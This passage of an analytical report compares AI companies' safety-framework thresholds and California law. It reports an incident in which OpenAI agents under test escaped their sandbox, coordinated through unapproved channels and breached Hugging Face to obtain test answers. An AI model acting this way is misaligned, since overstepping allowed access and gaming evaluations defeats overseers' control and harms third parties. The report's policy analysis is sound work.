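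This is far below the line by any definition based on damage. Nobody died or was hurt. Even a clean-up cost of $20 million, a high guess, would be a fiftieth of California's threshold and a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's. DeepMind would struggle to call the harm alone significant, let alone severe.

The frameworks that describe loss of control without counting victims come closer to covering this incident. DeepMind's tracked level for stealth covers models that could significantly undermine human control, whatever damage they do. Meta treats losing the ability to monitor a model in operation as a catastrophic outcome in itself. OpenAI hadn't quite lost that ability, because it had monitors that could have caught the activity but wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

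OpenAI's capability thresholds don't depend on damage either, so a model can be Critical without having harmed anyone. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several people who thought the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which should have triggered a halt in development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said that a plain reading of the threshold would include them, because they had worked for a whole weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. He also saw room for dispute, because the threshold requires working attacks on flaws "of all severity levels" and the breach might not have included the most serious kind, such as flaws that give control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In September, it named a different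 model, Astra, as Critical.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because of what could happen next. The agents had got around technical controls, worked together through unapproved channels, and taken dangerous actions that no person directed. OpenAI expected many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Its warning system had also failed. In late May, one of its teams had noticed unapproved internet access and messages between agents, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what they were dealing with. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

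With the access they had, the agents might have been able to alter some of the models and code that Hugging Face distributes to developers all over the world. NotPetya spread through that kind of channel, an update to Ukrainian tax software that thousands of companies had installed. The agents apparently had no reason to alter anything, since they wanted test answers. The damage they did was therefore a poor guide to the danger, just as a near miss between two airliners does no damage but still leads to an investigation.

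OpenAI quarantined the main model responsible and delayed its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false. The company described this as costly, with significant delays to its research.

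California's law did not apply because the breach hadn't caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A state emergency official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. His office said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. State Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation anyway.

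Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The damage was far too small to meet the bill's definition of critical harm, but developers would also have had to report safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. There was plenty of evidence of that risk in the breach. SB 53 has a similar reporting requirement for models that deceive their developers, but it excludes deception during evaluations. A governor's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats", and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger SB 53 either.

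### Which policies cover the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that other policies deal with harms below their lines. Those policies and the laws that apply alongside them differ mostly in who can enforce them.

| Policy or law | Examples of what it covers | Who enforces it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies and OpenAI's Model Spec | Scams, harassment, political campaigning, intimate images | The company, by training models to refuse and by closing accounts |
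| Internal incident plans | Whatever the company defines as a safety incident | The company, by investigating and stopping a run |
| Incident reporting under SB 53 | A death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights | The state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Ordinary criminal and civil law | Fraud, hacking, wrongful death, publishing intimate images | Prosecutors and courts, on behalf of victims or at their request |

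A usage policy mainly binds the customer. OpenAI can close the account of a scammer who breaks it, but an outsider usually has no claim under the policy if OpenAI enforces it badly. OpenAI can also rewrite the policy at will. The Model Spec is even less binding, because it describes how models ought to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. One of them, human agency, bears directly on manipulation, since OpenAI wants its models to help people make their own decisions. But the company conceded that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

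OpenAI's incident plan is broader than the law. It uses definitions chosen for practical decisions, and staff check separately whether they have to report an incident. The plan could therefore cover the Hugging Face breach when the statute didn't. Its weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether it followed the plan, and the warning signs in May went unheeded even though such a plan existed.

The statutory duties are narrow but have force, at least on paper. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the public, as well as developers, will be able to report critical safety incidents to the state. Employees who assess these risks also have whistleblower protection, according to the non-profit newsroom CalMatters (2025). The duties remain largely untested. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following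 its own framework. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

Ordinary law can be stricter than any of these frameworks. A family can sue over a death, and a prosecutor can charge a fraudster, without showing that 50 other people were harmed. Under a 2025 federal law, the Take It Down Act, publishing intimate images of someone without consent is a crime, even if AI made them, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users, and injured users can sue. Companies sometimes support such rules, as OpenAI did with a further California bill on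 how young people use AI (O’Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*).

But these laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, whereas a safety framework requires the company to look for the danger before release and hold the model back if necessary. A harm below the line doesn't trigger these precautions, even where the law on it is strict.

### Are the likelier harms neglected?

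A high threshold invites the objection that companies prepare for disasters that may never happen while their products do smaller harm every day. A rough calculation gives this objection weight, using invented percentages because nobody has much better ones. If frontier models created a 1% chance each year of a $200 billion cyberattack, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. If the same models increased online crime by 12% from the FBI's 2024 level, the added loss would also be about $2 billion a year, and it would be close to certain. OpenAI's framework would cover only the cyberattack risk.

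OpenAI justifies its high bar by saying that the gravest risks deserve the most attention and that its other safety work covers the rest. Anthropic made much the same point in 2023, when it described its policy as complementary to its work on misinformation, bias, toxicity and privacy. Its use policy separately banned direct and severe harm to individuals. The companies could add that equal expected losses don't need equal treatment. Banks, police and courts have long experience of fraud, and a company that notices a new kind of scam can block it the next month, but there may be no second chance with an engineered pathogen.

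This answer works well for fraud but less well for manipulation, where existing institutions are weaker. Voters have no equivalent of a bank refund, and an influence campaign may succeed without anyone noticing. The answer also covers only how much attention a harm gets, but the framework adds specific commitments, such as testing before release, a described threshold, and a promise to hold the model back. OpenAI kept working on persuasion after April 2025, and may have spent more on it than before, but it had given up those three commitments. Monitoring after release replaces them only if the company has decided beforehand what evidence would lead it to withdraw a model, and OpenAI hasn't published any such criteria for manipulation.

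## Does putting a number on harm change any decision?

A definition of severe harm can change which risks a framework covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, apparently because it didn't fit the company's definition. But for the risks a framework does cover, the developer still has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold and is safe enough to release. OpenAI and Anthropic made several of these decisions in 2026, and there is little public evidence that figures for deaths or dollars affected them.

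### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

The evidence for the rating is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model on 3 September. Both ways to reach a Critical rating in cybersecurity concern what a model can do to well-defended software without human help, so OpenAI tested this.

In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools, and asked it to break into each. The experts supervised for safety but couldn't offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system's access controls within 12 hours.

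Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested the model. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone could use that result to dispute the Critical rating, since the threshold refers to "hardened" systems. The dispute would be about how well defended a system has to be to count as hardened, and settling it wouldn't require an estimate of how much damage an attack would do.

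OpenAI mentions money once in its account of the threat. It lists three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems "with multibillion-dollar consequences". A $3 billion loss would fit that phrase, but it is less than a sixtieth of the $200 billion at which OpenAI's definition of severe harm naturally starts. Either OpenAI had a much larger loss in mind or it was treating a loss far below its own threshold as catastrophic. It didn't have to settle which, because it asked of each scenario whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that an attacker needs, and the answer is the same for a loss of $3 billion or $300 billion.

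Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Its public evidence for the safeguards is mostly percentages. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covers only the model, and other safeguards would catch some of what the model lets through. To estimate the expected harm from the remaining 8.5%, OpenAI would need to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they would try, and how much harm each success would do.

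Putting a number on harm may have changed decisions inside AI companies. OpenAI describes the published account of its safeguards as a summary of an internal report that informed the decision to release the model. But outsiders can't use an unpublished estimate to check the decision.

A different casualty figure in OpenAI's definition wouldn't have changed the rating, but it could have affected the safeguards. Many more people can carry out an attack that kills 50 than one that kills a million, so a company worried about the smaller attack has more people to stop. OpenAI's summary doesn't include this kind of reasoning.

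### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached the first of its chemical and biological thresholds described earlier (non-novel, or CB-1) but not the second (novel, or CB-2). Meta uses similar labels for different outcomes. Anthropic later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

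A severity anchor seems most likely to affect a rating at the second threshold, which includes the comparison with COVID-19. MCNAIR's outside review of the same decision for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, suggests that the comparison hasn't mattered yet. Anthropic based most of its conclusion on red-teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous help. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical advice. A model that can't replace scarce experts stays below the threshold however deadly the weapon would be, so Anthropic probably never had to decide whether the result would be as bad as COVID-19. It will have to decide that once a model meets the ability condition.

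The summary of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four risks in words. It calls the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI and from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons the rating is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings cover the risk that remains after safeguards, so they bear more directly on a release decision than a capability threshold does. But they are hard to interpret, because a very low risk of a disaster that kills a million people could be one in a thousand or one in ten million.

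Anthropic also concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do things that benefit the public. That may well be true, but readers can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic describes the costs only as "low" and the benefits as a list of activities.

The February report does contain one number about harm. Anthropic gave priority to the kinds of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example with a relative increase of at least 50%. It reasoned that if sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. Anthropic could therefore compare the two risks without estimating how many people either would kill. But a 50% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 0.002% to 0.003%. Anthropic used the figure to decide what to study,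 and didn't present it as an increase it would accept.

### An estimate worked through

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) did use deaths and probabilities. The paper, written for the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance. Part of it applies other industries' limits on mass-casualty accidents to Anthropic's definition of catastrophe, which still included figures at the time.

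The calculation needs four inputs:

- **Size of event.** The paper uses 1,000 or more deaths. Anthropic had written "thousands of deaths", so this is a little low, and it leaves out the $200 billion or more in damage that could also have made an event catastrophic.
- **Tolerance.** A 2016 survey by Flamberg and others found that the maximum accepted frequency for accidents of this size ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. The loosest limit came from Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1991, which later made it ten times stricter. The strictest is a Czech limit for hazardous facilities.
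- **Baseline.** Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, was above 1% a year.
- **Anthropic's threshold.** The company had tentatively said that a model would reach ASL-4, its highest safety level at the time, once AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The paper interprets this as AI adding as much risk as already exists.

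On these inputs, a model that just reaches ASL-4 adds about one such disaster per century, which is 100 times the loosest limit of one in 10,000 years. Anthropic planned to begin stricter safeguards at ASL-4, so it wasn't proposing to accept that risk. The criticism is that the safeguards would begin too late. The paper tentatively suggests setting ASL-4 within the range of the surveyed limits, and ASL-3 at a hundredth of whatever Anthropic chose for ASL-4. Both thresholds would apply to the risk before safeguards.

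Working backwards from the same numbers gives increases in risk too small for any uplift trial to detect. If the baseline chance of an attack is 1% a year, a model reaches the loosest limit when it raises that chance to 1.01%, a proportional increase of one part in 100. ASL-3 would begin at one part in 10,000. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory task unaided, and the model raises this to 20.2%, the same proportional increase as at the loosest limit. A trial would need more than 600,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would also have to assume that attacks become more likely in the same proportion as laboratory success, and nobody knows whether they do.

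The result depends just as much on the baseline. The table gives the added risk as a multiple of the loosest limit, for three baselines. Only the middle row uses the 2017 estimate.

| Yearly chance of an attack killing over 1,000 people, without AI | Model makes it 1% more likely | 50% more likely | Twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |

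Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected to Anthropic's threshold because it was relative. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. An unscrupulous company could also pick whichever study gave the highest baseline. They proposed limiting the absolute risk that a model adds. This gives every company the same fixed limit, but a company that measures how much its model helps people still has to multiply that figure by a baseline risk to know whether the model exceeds the limit. The choice of study then affects the risk estimate instead of the threshold.

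The estimate looks less alarming when converted into expected deaths, because one event per century with at least 1,000 deaths comes to at least ten deaths a year. The figure is ten only if every event kills exactly 1,000 people. If the average event killed a million, it would be 10,000 a year. A severity anchor gives only the smallest event that counts, and for pandemics most of the expected deaths could come from much larger events.

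The size of an event also doesn't determine whether its risk is acceptable. The 1991 British limit and the Czech limit apply to accidents of the same size, but one is a million times stricter than the other.

### What numbers would make easier

A shared unit would let people compare companies. OpenAI rates Astra High in biology and Anthropic puts Opus 5 at CB-1. Both ratings are mainly about helping people with little training to make known weapons, so the capability levels are roughly comparable, but the remaining risks aren't. OpenAI says that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and Anthropic called the equivalent risk "very low but not negligible" in February. Readers can't tell from these phrases which company's models are more likely to contribute to an attack.

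Two companies' expected death tolls would be comparable only if both had calculated them the same way, and companies don't even use the same starting point to measure how much a model helps. This is one reason Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted a government body or the Frontier Model Forum to standardise the thresholds.

Numbers should also help outside reviewers. The IAPS paper argued that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had caused a "significant increase" in risk, so nobody could verify that it had crossed the threshold. But reviewers have checked Anthropic's reasoning without figures for harm. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, published both an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. MCNAIR examined the evidence on Mythos 5.1 from public documents. Reviewers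 can assess an argument about what a model can do, but they would find it harder to show that a risk Anthropic calls "very low" is really "low", since the company would have to explain where one ends and the other begins.

Anthropic's two Risk Reports show how hard it can be to compare ratings over time when they are given in words. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares the ratings in the second report, published in August, with the earlier ones. Two got worse, though neither rose above "low". The risk from misaligned models went from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic revised its view of non-novel weapons after finding that a safeguard had had a gap for eleven months. The blogger writes that the rating for automated research "stays at" low, but in the February summary it was "very low". Anthropic may have changed it between the two reports,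 perhaps after METR's review, or the blogger may have treated the two phrases as the same. Even a rough number would make it clear whether the rating had moved.

The events that a risk rating covers can also change. In May, Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold to include weapons only as harmful as COVID-19. A "low" rating then covered more weapons than before, so the same rating in both reports wouldn't mean that the risk had stayed the same. A fixed death toll would have prevented this, or at least made the change visible.

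### What numbers would get wrong

The usual objection to putting a number on harm is false precision, and the IAPS calculation is a fair example. Changing one input tenfold changes the answer tenfold, and no one has good evidence for the inputs. A company that published "0.3 expected deaths a year" would be giving readers a guess that looks like a measurement.

This objection also applies to the current approach, because developers already use precise thresholds with weak foundations. In one of OpenAI's biology tests for the Critical level, a model predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at a score of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting it was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, but nobody can say how much more likely a pandemic would be at 0.60 than at 0.40. A company could at least show that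 uncertainty by publishing an estimate in deaths as a range, such as 0.01 to 100 expected deaths a year, and even an absurdly wide range would be informative.

Lack of data is a more serious problem. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but no one has caused a pandemic with the help of an AI model, and the best-known loss of control, the Hugging Face breach, did little damage. Anderson-Samways and colleagues concede that some risks may not be quantifiable even by subjective judgement, and recommend using descriptions alongside the numbers. Estimates of biological and cyber risks can at least start from past outbreaks and attacks, but for loss of control, developers would probably have to rely almost entirely on descriptions.

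Even the tests that developers rely on can mislead. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known flaws in a browser's software. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had probably learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one and used it instead. An estimate of financial losses based on this score would contain the same error, which would be much harder to spot in a dollar figure.

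Published limits could also give companies a reason to shade their estimates. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic argued its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. With a limit on expected deaths, a company could bring its estimate under the limit by choosing the optimistic end of the range for the baseline, the number of attackers and every other input. That concern seems right, but a company has the same incentive when it chooses between "low" and "moderate", and a critic can at least dispute a number input by input.

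If a developer published an estimate that its model had a 0.5% chance each year of contributing to an attack that killed 2,000 people, and such an attack happened, plaintiffs would probably make the estimate central to their lawsuit. This gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to prefer words to numbers, but it is a weaker reason for the public to accept words, because California's rule against misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Developers could also give their estimates to a regulator in confidence, as they do with some trade secrets. The public could not then compare developers' estimates, but the regulator could still check them.

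Finally, a fixed threshold draws attention away from smaller harms. Irregular estimated that each successful attack by Astra cost about a third as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. Cheaper attacks would probably mean more attacks, but a team that started from the threshold and worked backwards to what could cause that much harm could miss a rise in small attacks.

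OpenAI does test for smaller harms. The Astra system card reports how the model handles conversations about self-harm, requests for help with fraud, and users under 18. But these tests don't determine whether a model is rated High or Critical, and only those ratings trigger the framework's required safeguards. Dropping the figures wouldn't bring smaller harms under those safeguards, since Anthropic's policy has no figures and its examples of catastrophic risk leave even more harms below the threshold. DeepMind's lower tier for "significant but not severe" harm is a better solution, and a company could add one whether it defines its tiers in words or in numbers.
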